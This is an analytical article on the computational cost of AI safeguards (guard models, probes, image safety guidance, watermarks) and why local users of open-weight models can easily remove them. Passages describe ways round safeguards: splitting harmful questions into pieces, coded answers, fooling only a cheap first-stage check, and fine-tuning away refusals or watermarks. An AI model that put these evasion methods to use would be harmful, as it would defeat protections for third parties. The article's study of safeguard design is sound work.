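# The runtime cost of AI safeguards and their removal from open-weight models

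## Safeguards that run with the model, and what downloading changes

AI safeguards are meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Some are part of the model itself. Others are separate programs or extra calculations that run each time someone uses the model, and these take time, memory and computing power. A company that offers a model over the internet runs them on its own machines and controls them. But many capable models are free to download, and a person who runs one at home decides which of the extra programs to run with it.

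### Weights, inference and open release

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets during training by adjusting them repeatedly against examples. Inference is the use of the finished model, when a computer uses the weights to turn a prompt into text or an image. Training happens before release and takes far more computation than answering a single request, while inference happens at every request.

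In August 2025, OpenAI released two language models under the name gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger one took 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, and the smaller one took almost ten times less. Yet the smaller model's 20.9 billion parameters fit into a 12.8 GiB file, and it runs on an ordinary home computer with 16 GB of memory.

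An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish this from open-source release, since most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private. Users of open-weight models can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt the model to a minority language or a narrow professional task, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models of 2026 matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

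Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model from a system, which is one or more models together with the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window and a content filter. A hosted chatbot is a system, but people who download weights get only a model. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems and decide for themselves how to keep them safe.

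### The kinds of inference-time safeguard

An inference-time safeguard is a protection that operates while the model is in use, on the prompt, during generation or on the output. The simplest is a safety filter, a separate classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) that blocks a prompt or an output. A guard model is a full language model that judges the prompts or answers of another model. One example, gpt-oss-safeguard, takes a written policy and a piece of content and judges whether the content breaks the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) stresses that the policy is an input rather than trained in, so whoever runs the guard can rewrite the rules without retraining it.

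A probe is a tiny classifier that monitors a model by reading its internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. Watermarking adds a hidden pattern to the output so that a detector can later recognise the text or image as AI-made.

Safety guidance belongs to image generation and needs a little more explanation. Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, start from random noise and clean it up in steps. At each step the model predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the current picture $z_t$. In ordinary guidance it predicts twice, once with the user's prompt $c$ and once without, and the software exaggerates the difference by a factor $\alpha$ greater than 1, so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Safety guidance adds a third prediction, for a text $s$ that describes unwanted content, and pushes the picture away from it. In simplified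 form:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)] - \eta\,[\epsilon(z_t, s) - \epsilon(z_t)]$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the push. The last term is the safeguard, and it adds computation because it requires an extra prediction at every step of every image.

### One request in two places

The deployer of a hosted chatbot, meaning whoever runs the model for others, typically puts its own instructions ahead of the user's question and also runs filters. On its Azure OpenAI service, for example, Microsoft runs both the prompt and the model's answer through classification models. The default set-up that Microsoft describes also includes blocklists, changes to the prompt, and content credentials, which label outputs as AI-generated.

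OpenAI runs its own checks in stages. In domains such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers flag content that might be relevant, and a slower guard model called Safety Reasoner examines only that content. For images and for the video generator Sora 2, Safety Reasoner evaluates the output step by step and blocks unsafe generations as they form. Sometimes the check runs alongside the answer so the user does not have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene afterwards. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that this kind of safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

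Microsoft also looks at how often and how severely a customer's prompts and answers trigger the classifiers, which assign content a severity level. Authorised employees may read what the system has flagged. Microsoft says this is meant to find recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of its code of conduct, which a filter could not detect from a single message.

If the same person downloads an open-weight model and asks it the same question at home, the prompt goes directly to the model and the answer comes directly back.

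| Step | Hosted service | Same weights on a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions ahead of the prompt | The deployer writes them | The local user writes them or leaves them out |
| Input filter | Runs on the deployer's servers | Absent unless the user installs one |
| Model, with its trained refusals | Runs | Runs |
| Output filter | Runs on the deployer's servers | Absent unless the user installs one |
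| Label or watermark on the output | The deployer can add it | Absent unless the local software or the weights add it |
| Log and abuse monitoring | The deployer keeps it | The deployer has no view of the request |
| Later fixes | Reach every user at once | Reach those who choose to download them |

The local user could rebuild part of the hosted system. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose, as a download that runs on infrastructure the user controls. But the smaller guard is a fine-tuned version of the smaller gpt-oss model, so it should need about as much memory as the model it guards, and a 16 GB machine doesn't have room for both at once. A few releases include a filter, as the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion did, but the user can turn it off. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say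 that such tools are well worth releasing with open models but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same judgement.

Some of a hosted model's safeguards cannot be recreated on a downloaded copy. A local user can install a filter, but revoking access is useful only when someone else controls the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer of a hosted model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded.

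The effect of downloading a model depends largely on who controls the machine it runs on. A hospital or software firm that downloads open weights and serves them to its own staff or customers becomes a deployer. It can choose to run filters and keep logs, and the people who use its service fall in the middle column of the table. The problem arises when someone runs the model locally for their own use, since that person is both deployer and customer.

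### Safeguards inside the weights, and two awkward cases

One row of the table hardly changes, because the downloaded model still has whatever its developer trained into it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the training data, especially hazardous biological knowledge, and then trained the models to refuse a wide range of requests. These are weight-level safeguards, which means they are part of the parameters that users download. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) made the same distinction early on for image models. It noted that a user with access to the parameters can easily circumvent filters and guidance, and proposed changing the weights so that the model could no longer produce the unwanted concept. The paper claimed that access to the weights would not help a user get around this, which was too hopeful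 as a general rule. Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, and AISI describes trained refusal as often easy to reverse. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that external guard models remain useful at deployment but cannot stop anyone from altering the weights.

One way to tell the two kinds of safeguard apart is to ask whether the protection would remain if someone copied only the weight file to another computer and ran it with different software. If it would, the safeguard is weight-level. This test is less clear-cut in two cases.

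A safety instruction in the prompt, such as a line telling a customer-service bot to decline medical questions, is plain text that is not in the model file, so it counts as an inference-time safeguard. It also adds a little computation to each run because the model has more words to process. But the instruction works because of how the model was trained. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by source, with the system message first, then the developer's message, then the user's. On a hosted service, the company writes the system message, so the ranking protects the company's rules against a user who tries to talk the model out of them. When a user runs the model at home, the ranking is still in the weights, but the user writes the system message and so gets top priority.

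The other case is a watermark that the model's own decoder produces. Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which a final component, the decoder, turns into pixels. In the original Stable Diffusion release, watermarking was a separate step after the decoder and was very easy to remove. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, instead retrained the decoder so that every image it produces carries a hidden 48-bit signature. The retraining took about a minute on one graphics processor and used fewer than 500 images. An unmarked picture should match about half of the 48 bits by chance, so a near-complete match is strong evidence that the image came from the retrained decoder. The detector caught 99% of unedited watermarked images at a calculated false-alarm rate of one in a billion.

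Although the watermark is added during generation, it belongs with the weight-level safeguards because it passes the copying test and adds no measurable time per image. The four add-on methods in the same comparison took between 0.11 and 0.45 seconds. Fernandez and colleagues found that retraining the decoder to remove the watermark damaged the images, but a year later Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, removed it by fine-tuning and kept the visual quality. Removal still requires changing the model, which is more work than leaving out a separate step.

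Whether a safeguard comes with a downloaded model depends on where it sits, not when it acts. The amount of computation it uses at runtime is also a less reliable guide than it seems. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with deliberative alignment, a method in which a model learns safety policies and reasons about them before it answers. That safeguard is in the weights, but the extra reasoning presumably takes some computation whenever it happens. Most weight-level safeguards add almost no computation at inference, but the definition should not require this.

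### The argument

From the difference between the hosted and the home request, one can build a short argument about releasing weights:

1. Inference-time safeguards cost something on every run, in time, memory, computation or harmless outputs blocked by mistake.
2. The local user bears this cost, while much of the benefit goes to other people, such as someone whose face would have appeared in a fake image.
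3. The local user can remove these safeguards cheaply.
4. Therefore many local users will remove them, and decisions about releasing weights cannot rely on them.

The third premise is the least controversial, at least for filters and guard models that are separate from the weights. The first two depend partly on measurement, and the size of the runtime cost matters because a delay that nobody notices gives nobody a reason to remove a safeguard.

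The first of the two conclusions in the last line is a prediction about behaviour, and people who can easily remove a safeguard won't necessarily do so. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and worry more about a smaller group of highly motivated malicious users. If people do remove safeguards in large numbers, it may be because they object to being refused, in which case they would be just as likely to remove a filter that needed no extra compute. Where a model comes without a filter, as gpt-oss did, users have no external safeguard to remove, so running the model without one takes even less motive than premise 3 supposes.

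The conclusion about release could hold even if the prediction failed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that people without much skill or equipment do not have to modify a model themselves. A capable team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. If removal mostly happens this way, the share of users who would remove the safeguards themselves is a poor guide to how many will run the model without them.

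## What safeguards cost in time, memory and blocked outputs

The case against relying on inference-time safeguards starts from the premise that they add overhead to every run. The lightest probes add a tiny fraction of a percent to the model's computation, while one recent image safeguard more than triples the time needed to generate an image. A safeguard can also add little overhead of one kind and a lot of another, so it helps to consider four kinds separately.

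Latency is the extra time the user waits. Memory is the space the safeguard's weights and working data occupy. Computation is the amount of arithmetic, which determines electricity use and how many requests a machine can handle in an hour. A false block is a harmless request or output that the safeguard stops. Overhead is the added time, memory or computation as a share of what the unprotected model uses.

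### Why a guard can add no delay and still need a second processor

Suppose a hosted language model takes $m = 300$ milliseconds (ms) to read a prompt and produce its first word, and a guard model takes $g = 60$ ms to judge the same prompt. If the guard runs first, the user waits $m + g = 360$ ms. If both start at once on separate processors, the user waits $\max(m, g) = 300$ ms, because the guard finishes before the first word is ready. Both arrangements require the same amount of computation, and the deployer still needs a processor with room for the guard.

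Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested prompt classifiers at the AI company Anthropic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, they write that a small classifier running beside a much larger model need not delay the first token (a token is a word or part of a word). Delay is harder to avoid when checking the answer, because a separate classifier cannot judge a token until the model has produced it, so it always runs at least one step behind. To stop harmful text before anyone reads it, a deployer must hold back each portion until the classifier has checked it.

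Most home computers have one graphics card. Two models can share it, but they then compete for the same arithmetic units, and running them in parallel saves little. They also have to fit. At the usual 16-bit precision each parameter takes 2 bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 16\ \text{GB}.$$

A 24 GB card, which is large for a home computer, holds this model and leaves 8 GB for the conversation's working data. An 8-billion-parameter guard needs another 16 GB. Together the two models need 32 GB, plus working data, so they do not fit on the card.

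To fit both models on the card, the user could compress the guard by storing each parameter in fewer bits. The smaller gpt-oss model has 20.9 billion parameters in 12.8 GiB, or about 0.66 bytes each. At that density the guard would shrink to a little over 5 GB, and the pair would fit with less than 3 GB to spare. But compression can reduce accuracy, and few home users can test whether a compressed guard still catches what it should. The user could instead keep the guard on disk and load it for each check, but moving 16 GB on and off the card takes seconds each time. The user could also choose a much smaller guard.

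Unlike slowdowns and blocked outputs, memory use has a threshold. If a pair of models needs 10% more memory than the graphics card has, it either fails to load or spills into much slower memory, whereas running 10% slower is only a mild nuisance.

### Image guidance and the third prediction

With ordinary guidance, an image generator makes two noise predictions per step, so a typical 50 steps take 100 passes through the network. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, introduced the best-known form of safety guidance, with its third prediction. Their safety text $s$ lists 20 kinds of unwanted content, from hate and nudity to theft and cruelty. With the same symbols as in the simplified formula, the software uses

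$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma_t],$$

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,[\epsilon(z_t, s) - \epsilon(z_t)] + m\,\nu_t.$$

The term $\gamma_t$ is the push away from unwanted content, and the factor $\mu$ makes it selective. The software calculates $\mu$ separately for each element of the compressed picture:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1, |\phi|) & \text{where } \epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, s) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

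$$\phi = k\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, s)]$$

Here $k$ sets the strength and $\lambda$ is a small threshold, which Schramowski and colleagues recommend keeping between 0 and 0.03. Where the difference between the two predictions exceeds the threshold, the safeguard leaves the element alone. (The formula as published has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the accompanying text describes a cap at 1.)

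The last term, $m\,\nu_t$, is momentum. It carries over part of the earlier corrections, so that corrections that keep pointing in the same direction grow stronger. For the first 5 to 20 steps, the warm-up, the software applies no correction, so that the composition of the picture can form undisturbed. The software still has to compute the third prediction during the warm-up, because momentum already builds up in those steps.

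Safe Latent Diffusion needs 150 passes where ordinary guidance needs 100. If the passes accounted for all the running time, the overhead would be 50%. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured an overhead close to that in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They generated images in batches of four with Stable Diffusion 1.4, at 50 steps, and included an unprotected run.

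| Method | Time for four images | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 15.8 s | 8.23 GB |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.7 s | 13.5 GB |
| SAFREE | 23.2 s | 13.6 GB |
| Safe Text embedding Guidance, fastest setting | 23.9 s | 45.4 GB |
| Safe Text embedding Guidance, slowest setting | 50.8 s | 45.4 GB |

Safe Latent Diffusion increased generation time by 44% and memory use by 64%. The increase in time is slightly under 50%, presumably because some of the work, such as turning the finished result into pixels, happens only once per image. SAFREE, which removes the part of the prompt's numerical representation that points towards unwanted content, has about the same overhead.

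Safe Text embedding Guidance, proposed by Na and colleagues, periodically estimates what the finished picture will look like, runs a detector on the estimate, and works out how to change the prompt's representation to improve the detector's score. This requires keeping many intermediate results in memory, which explains the 45.4 GB. With 16-bit arithmetic, the method uses 22.8 GB, which just fits on a 24 GB card, and its fastest setting takes 14.0 seconds. That is faster than the unprotected model in the table, but that model ran at full precision and would also speed up with 16-bit arithmetic.

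Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Collides* that a single safety text covering every kind of harm works poorly, because the directions away from different harms partly cancel. With prompts for sexual images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced harmful pictures 67.2% of the time. Guidance away from sexual content alone cut this to 3.2%, but guidance away from all seven of their categories at once cut it only to 48.8%. They instead make a separate prediction for each category at every step and steer away only from the category that best matches the picture so far. The number of predictions grows with the number of categories, and seven categories require nine predictions per step.

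On one H100, a data-centre processor, SAFREE took 3.9 seconds per image at 50 steps and Safe Latent Diffusion took 4.0 seconds. The seven-category version took 10.2 or 10.3 seconds (the text and the table differ slightly), or 2.58 times as long as Safe Latent Diffusion. Xiang and colleagues did not time the unprotected model, but their other timings allow an estimate. Each added category took about one second, so removing the single safety prediction from Safe Latent Diffusion should reduce its time to about 3 seconds. On that basis, Safe Latent Diffusion adds roughly a third to the unprotected model's time, and the seven-category version adds about 240%.

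The benefit of the extra seconds depends on the test. On I2P, a set of prompts collected mostly from real users, Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the share of harmful images from 42.2% to 12.7% and added about one second per image. Another six seconds reduced it only to 10.2%. On T2VSafetyBench, the same additional six seconds reduced the harmful share from 25.2% to 9.8%.

Timings from different papers are hard to compare. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) also timed SAFREE on an H100 at 50 steps, using the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.4, and got 4.94 seconds, a quarter more than Xiang and colleagues. *PromptSafe* (2025) reports 0.58 seconds per image for both the unprotected model and its own method, and 3.9 times as long for variants of Safe Latent Diffusion. Going from two predictions to three cannot explain a fourfold slowdown, so differences in software or settings probably account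 for most of it. The ratios Na and colleagues measured fit the mechanism, so they deserve more trust.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) used a smaller card, an RTX A5000 with 24 GB, to generate about 83,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, some with safeguards and some without. Each image took 6 to 7 seconds. At that speed, an overhead of a third to a half would add two or three seconds per image, a delay that would matter little for a single image but would be noticeable to someone generating hundreds to pick the best.

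The percentage overhead can be larger on newer models, because a fixed extra step adds proportionally more time to a more efficient model. FLUX-dev, a more recent open-weight image generator, has ordinary guidance trained into it and makes only one prediction per step, so adding a second prediction for unwanted content doubles the work. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) measured 25.59 seconds per image for the plain model and 50.39 seconds with standard negative guidance, an overhead of 97%. The test involved keeping named objects out of pictures, but the calculation is the same for safety. The doubling is avoidable, since VSF, an alternative in the same comparison, took only 29.45 seconds.

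A safeguard can also limit delays by using extra time only where it is needed. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) describes a safeguard with an adjustable computing budget. As the budget rose, the time per image went from 1.91 to 7.06 seconds. The median for ordinary photo captions, however, stayed between 1.8 and 1.9 seconds at every setting, so a user with harmless prompts would barely notice the safeguard.

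Guidance seldom blocks anything outright, but it can make harmless pictures worse or less faithful to the prompt. Schramowski and colleagues reported no adverse effect on image quality or on how well pictures matched their prompts. Later tests at stronger settings did find a weaker match, as measured by the CLIP score. Xiang and colleagues used the strongest configuration, and the score fell from 31.43 to 29.22 on harmless captions. Na and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 31.96 to 31.29. The damage seems to depend mostly on how strong the user or deployer makes the guidance.

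### Text guards, from 8 milliseconds to most of a second

The smallest text classifiers add little delay and use little memory. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents three that label a prompt safe or unsafe and mark the words that explain the label. On an H100, with one prompt at a time, the smallest (22 million parameters) took 7.8 ms and used 1.0 GB of memory, and the largest (304 million) took 14.6 ms and used 3.1 GB. Any of them would fit beside an 8-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB card.

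Much of a full-size guard model's running time depends on how much text it generates. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed a range of these models on batches of eight inputs.

| Guard | Parameters | Tokens written per verdict | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 3 | 29 ms |
| REALGUARD | 8 billion | 15 | 57 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 12 | 64 ms |
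| GuardReasoner | 8 billion | 285 | 792 ms |

GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and this reasoning takes up almost all of its 285 tokens. REALGUARD starts from the same trained model but replaces the written reasoning with a few internal steps that produce no text. It can generate an explanation afterwards if an auditor wants one, which adds about a quarter of a second.

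Islam and Surdeanu list GuardReasoner at 26.66 to 35.77 ms, more than twenty times faster than the 792 ms that Liu and colleagues measured. They took these figures from the paper that introduced GuardReasoner instead of timing it themselves. They treated the figures as comparable because that paper also used an H100, although the type of processor is only part of the set-up.

To write one token, a processor has to read all of the model's weights, which take up 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter guard. An H100 reads roughly 3,000 GB a second, so each token takes at least 5 ms, and writing 285 tokens for a single input would take around 1.5 seconds. No single user could get the answer in 36 ms, so that figure only makes sense if the processor handled many inputs together, reading the weights once for all of them, and someone divided the total time by the number of inputs. The memory figure also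 suggests batching. Islam and Surdeanu list 78 GB for every size of GuardReasoner from 1 to 8 billion parameters, although the smallest needs only about 2 GB for its weights. The software had probably reserved nearly all of an 80 GB card to process large batches.

Even the 792 ms is probably the time for a batch divided by its eight inputs, so both figures measure throughput, which matters to a company with a queue of requests, rather than the time one person would wait. A 24 GB home card reads its memory at about 1,000 GB a second, a third of the speed of an H100. At 16 ms per token, GuardReasoner's 285 tokens would take at least 4.5 seconds per check, while Llama Guard 3 could write its three tokens in about 50 ms, plus the time to read the prompt.

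Comparing guards by copied timings can even make a smaller model look slower than a larger one. Islam and Surdeanu list the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 at 58.88 ms, again taken from another paper. That is twice the time Liu and colleagues measured for the version eight times larger.

Written reasoning adds little accuracy. Accuracy is usually measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a guard misses harmful content or flags harmless content. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner averaged 83.95. Without written reasoning, Qwen3Guard-Gen scored 84.50 when borderline cases counted as safe, and REALGUARD scored 84.91. The small classifiers are less accurate, but mainly on unfamiliar material. On the WildGuardMix test set, the largest of Islam and Surdeanu's classifiers scored 87.7 after training on the matching training data,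 close to GuardReasoner's 89.0, but only 79.0 after training on a different collection. These classifiers judge only the prompt, so they would miss a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

### False blocks depend on the threshold

A classifier scores each prompt and flags those above a chosen threshold as unsafe. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones. Because most prompts are harmless, even a modest error rate blocks many of them.

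Islam and Surdeanu tested one of their classifiers on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts of which fewer than 7% are unsafe. It caught 89.5% of the unsafe prompts, but only 54% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. If 70 of every 1,000 prompts were unsafe, the classifier would catch 63 of them and also block about 53 of the 930 harmless ones, or about one in 18. Choosing a better threshold raised its F1 score from about 67 to 75 with no extra computation.

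Safeguards also block some kinds of harmless requests more often than others. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did, even though they had set both to refuse the same share of general conversations. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a safeguard will block a chemistry student whose questions resemble the ones it looks for. Image filters, including the one that came with Stable Diffusion, also make mistakes of this kind.

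### How Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers

The best-documented reduction in overhead comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version, published in 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computation by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless queries, or about one in 260.

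That version had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers got past it by splitting a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model answer in a code that made no sense without the question. Anthropic's researchers then built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to get past, but it used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. To reduce the compute needed, they put a lighter check in front of it.

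The saving follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the first check costs $c_1$ for each exchange and sends a share $p$ of exchanges to a second check that costs $c_2$. Out of $N$ exchanges, all $N$ go through the first check and $pN$ through the second. The total is $Nc_1 + pNc_2$, so the average cost per exchange is

$$C = c_1 + p\,c_2.$$

In the first two-stage system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With $c_2 = 1$,

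$$C = 0.333 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.433.$$

Together, the two classifiers use 43% of the compute the second would use alone. The first accounts for 0.333 of that 0.433, or 77%, which matches the share the researchers report. It uses less compute per check than the second, but it has to check everything.

The next step was to replace that classifier with a probe, which reads activations that the protected model has already computed. In the paper's example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, and a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. The first check is then practically free. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, which gives

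$$C \approx 0 + 0.055 \times 1 = 0.055.$$

That is an eighth of 0.433, and the researchers report an eightfold reduction.

| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Refusals in real traffic | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
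| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Anthropic puts the overhead of the final system at roughly 1% for traffic to its Claude Opus 4.0 model. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%. Overhead can differ widely between hosted services: OpenAI reports using up to 16% of total computing power in some launches for a guard that reasons about the content it checks.

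Runtime overhead fell by a factor of 5.4 between the exchange classifier and the first two-stage system, but only part of that drop came from adding a first stage. A newer, more efficient second classifier accounted for a factor of 3 by itself. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the first stage, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts.

The drop in refusals is even less connected to the design. Anthropic compares the final system's flag rate of 0.05% (one query in 2,000) with the original system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham, Wei and colleagues retrained the older design and reset its threshold, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require the probe or the second stage, and the final system refused slightly more than the two-stage version before it. The 0.05% figure also comes from a trial in which the classifiers ran on live traffic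 without acting on it, and it includes every flagged query, even any that deserved a refusal.

In a two-stage check, anything the first stage passes as harmless never reaches the better classifier, so an attacker needs to fool only the first stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned of this weakness when they first tried probes for such checks. The later attack tests are reassuring on this point. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no single method that worked on all eight dangerous questions they had been given.

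### Which savings survive on a home computer

A probe adds almost no computation or memory use, whether the model runs on a home computer or in a data centre. It needs no second model, and open weights give the user access to the activations it reads. However, a probe works only with the model it was built for, so someone has to train one for each open-weight model, and the software that runs the model has to support it. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, Anthropic's probe alone did almost as well as the separate classifier. A developer could therefore publish a useful probe along with a model's weights.

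Adding a second stage brings back the memory problem. The formula $c_1 + p\,c_2$ applies to computation, because the second classifier runs only on the exchanges that reach it, but its weights have to stay in memory throughout. A home user whose probe escalates 5.5% of exchanges saves 94.5% of the guard's computation but still needs 16 GB of memory for it. The user could instead load the guard from disk each time the probe escalates an exchange, which would delay those exchanges by several seconds.

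A data centre avoids this by sharing one guard among many copies of the main model. If each copy sends 5.5% of its traffic to the guard, and the guard handles exchanges about as fast as the main model, one guard can serve about 18 copies, and its 16 GB comes to less than 1 GB per copy. A hosted guard can also process many customers' prompts in a batch, reading its weights once for all of them, while a guard on a home computer reads them again for every prompt from its one user. The low times per input in many papers depend on this kind of hosting, as does running the check in parallel without adding delay, which requires a spare processor.

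Image guidance benefits less from running in a data centre, because each extra prediction applies to only one picture and can't be reused for others. A hosting company with faster processors finishes sooner, but the extra prediction takes up about the same share of its work as it does for a home user.

The escalated share $p$ also depends on the user. Anthropic's 5.5% is an average over many customers, most of whom never raise the subjects its classifiers are meant to detect. A home computer has only one or a few users. If one of them writes crime fiction or studies toxicology, a probe trained on violence or poisons might escalate half of that person's exchanges. With a first check that takes a third as much computation as the second, the average would be $0.333 + 0.5 = 0.833$ of the second check's computation. That saves only 17%, compared with 57% when a tenth of exchanges are escalated.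 If more than two-thirds are escalated, the first check adds more computation than it saves. The same person would probably also see the most false blocks.

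## Who pays, who benefits, and when a user removes a safeguard

A person who runs a filter at home bears its whole cost, while most of the protection goes to other people, such as the subject of a fake nude or the target of a fraudulent email. Economists call this protection a positive externality, a benefit that goes to someone who had no part in the decision. People tend to provide too little of such benefits because whoever decides bears the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit.

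The external benefit also varies greatly between users. A filter against fake nudes protects nobody when it runs on the computer of someone who would never make one. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the minority of users who would otherwise do harm, and they have the most reason to switch the filter off.

### Five parties and what each controls

Up to five parties affect whether a safeguard runs: the developer, the hosting company, the deployer, the maker of the interface software and the local user.

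The developer pays for safety work done before release. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) gives a fairly full list of this work for the FLUX.2 image models. The company filtered sexual material out of the training data, fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress unwanted concepts, and hired the testing firm Cinder to attack Black Forest Labs' models and rival models with nearly 4,000 prompts. The fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions.

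In return, the developer gains influence and customers. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an open release can draw users into the developer's ecosystem, turn a competitor's paid product into a commodity, and establish a technical standard. Some developers now release models for personal computers. In August 2026, Meta launched Muse Glimmer, a family of models for laptops (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Two months later it released the much larger Muse Spark Open, which it promotes for use on a powerful desktop Mac (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*).

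The developer's control mostly ends at the download. Black Forest Labs still asks websites to take down misuse of its models, but that can't reach a private machine. Commey describes the developer's incentive with a short formula:

$$U = \pi - \chi J$$

Here $\pi$ is the developer's profit from a release, $J$ is the expected harm, and $\chi$ is the share of the harm that the developer bears. Suppose a developer makes a $10 million profit from a release that causes $100 million of harm, and bears 5% of that harm. The developer still gains $5 million, although the harm is ten times the profit. Commey adds that a developer earning subscription fees from a closed model may make the opposite error, withholding the model even when the public, including people who defend computer systems, would gain more from its release.

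The hosting company owns the processors and sells access to the model. It pays for the guard's computation and for staff who review flagged material, and it loses customers when the guard blocks too many harmless requests. In return, it can sell the guarded service to cautious customers, and it controls every request that passes through its machines.

The deployer is often the same firm, as with ChatGPT, but not always. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of a travel agency that rents a model from a cloud company and offers its customers a chatbot. If a customer asks about cancelling a booking and the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. So the agency gets much of the benefit of safeguards, and it pays for them either through the host's price or by running them on its own processors. It controls the chatbot's instructions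 and any filters it adds to the host's.

On a home computer, the maker of the interface software takes over part of the deployer's role. The maker is the person or company behind the program that loads the weights and provides a chat window or a page for making images. The maker decides whether the program includes a filter and whether it is on by default. Inference runs on users' machines, so the maker pays nothing for it, but has to write and maintain the code for any filter and receives complaints when the program is slow or refuses a request. The maker benefits by gaining users.

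Default safeguards may matter a good deal. In Commey's model, they prevent some share of the misuse by opportunistic users but none by skilled attackers, who remove them. Commey doesn't estimate that share, and recommends that developers measure it before a release, separately from the nuisance to legitimate users.

Many interface programs are open source, so anyone can publish a copy with a different default. Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that legal duties should follow what each party knows and controls. One of Slater's examples is a California law that requires operating system providers to collect users' ages. Lawmakers revised it to exempt those who distribute their software under terms that let recipients copy, change and redistribute it.

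The local user pays the whole runtime cost and controls everything on the machine.

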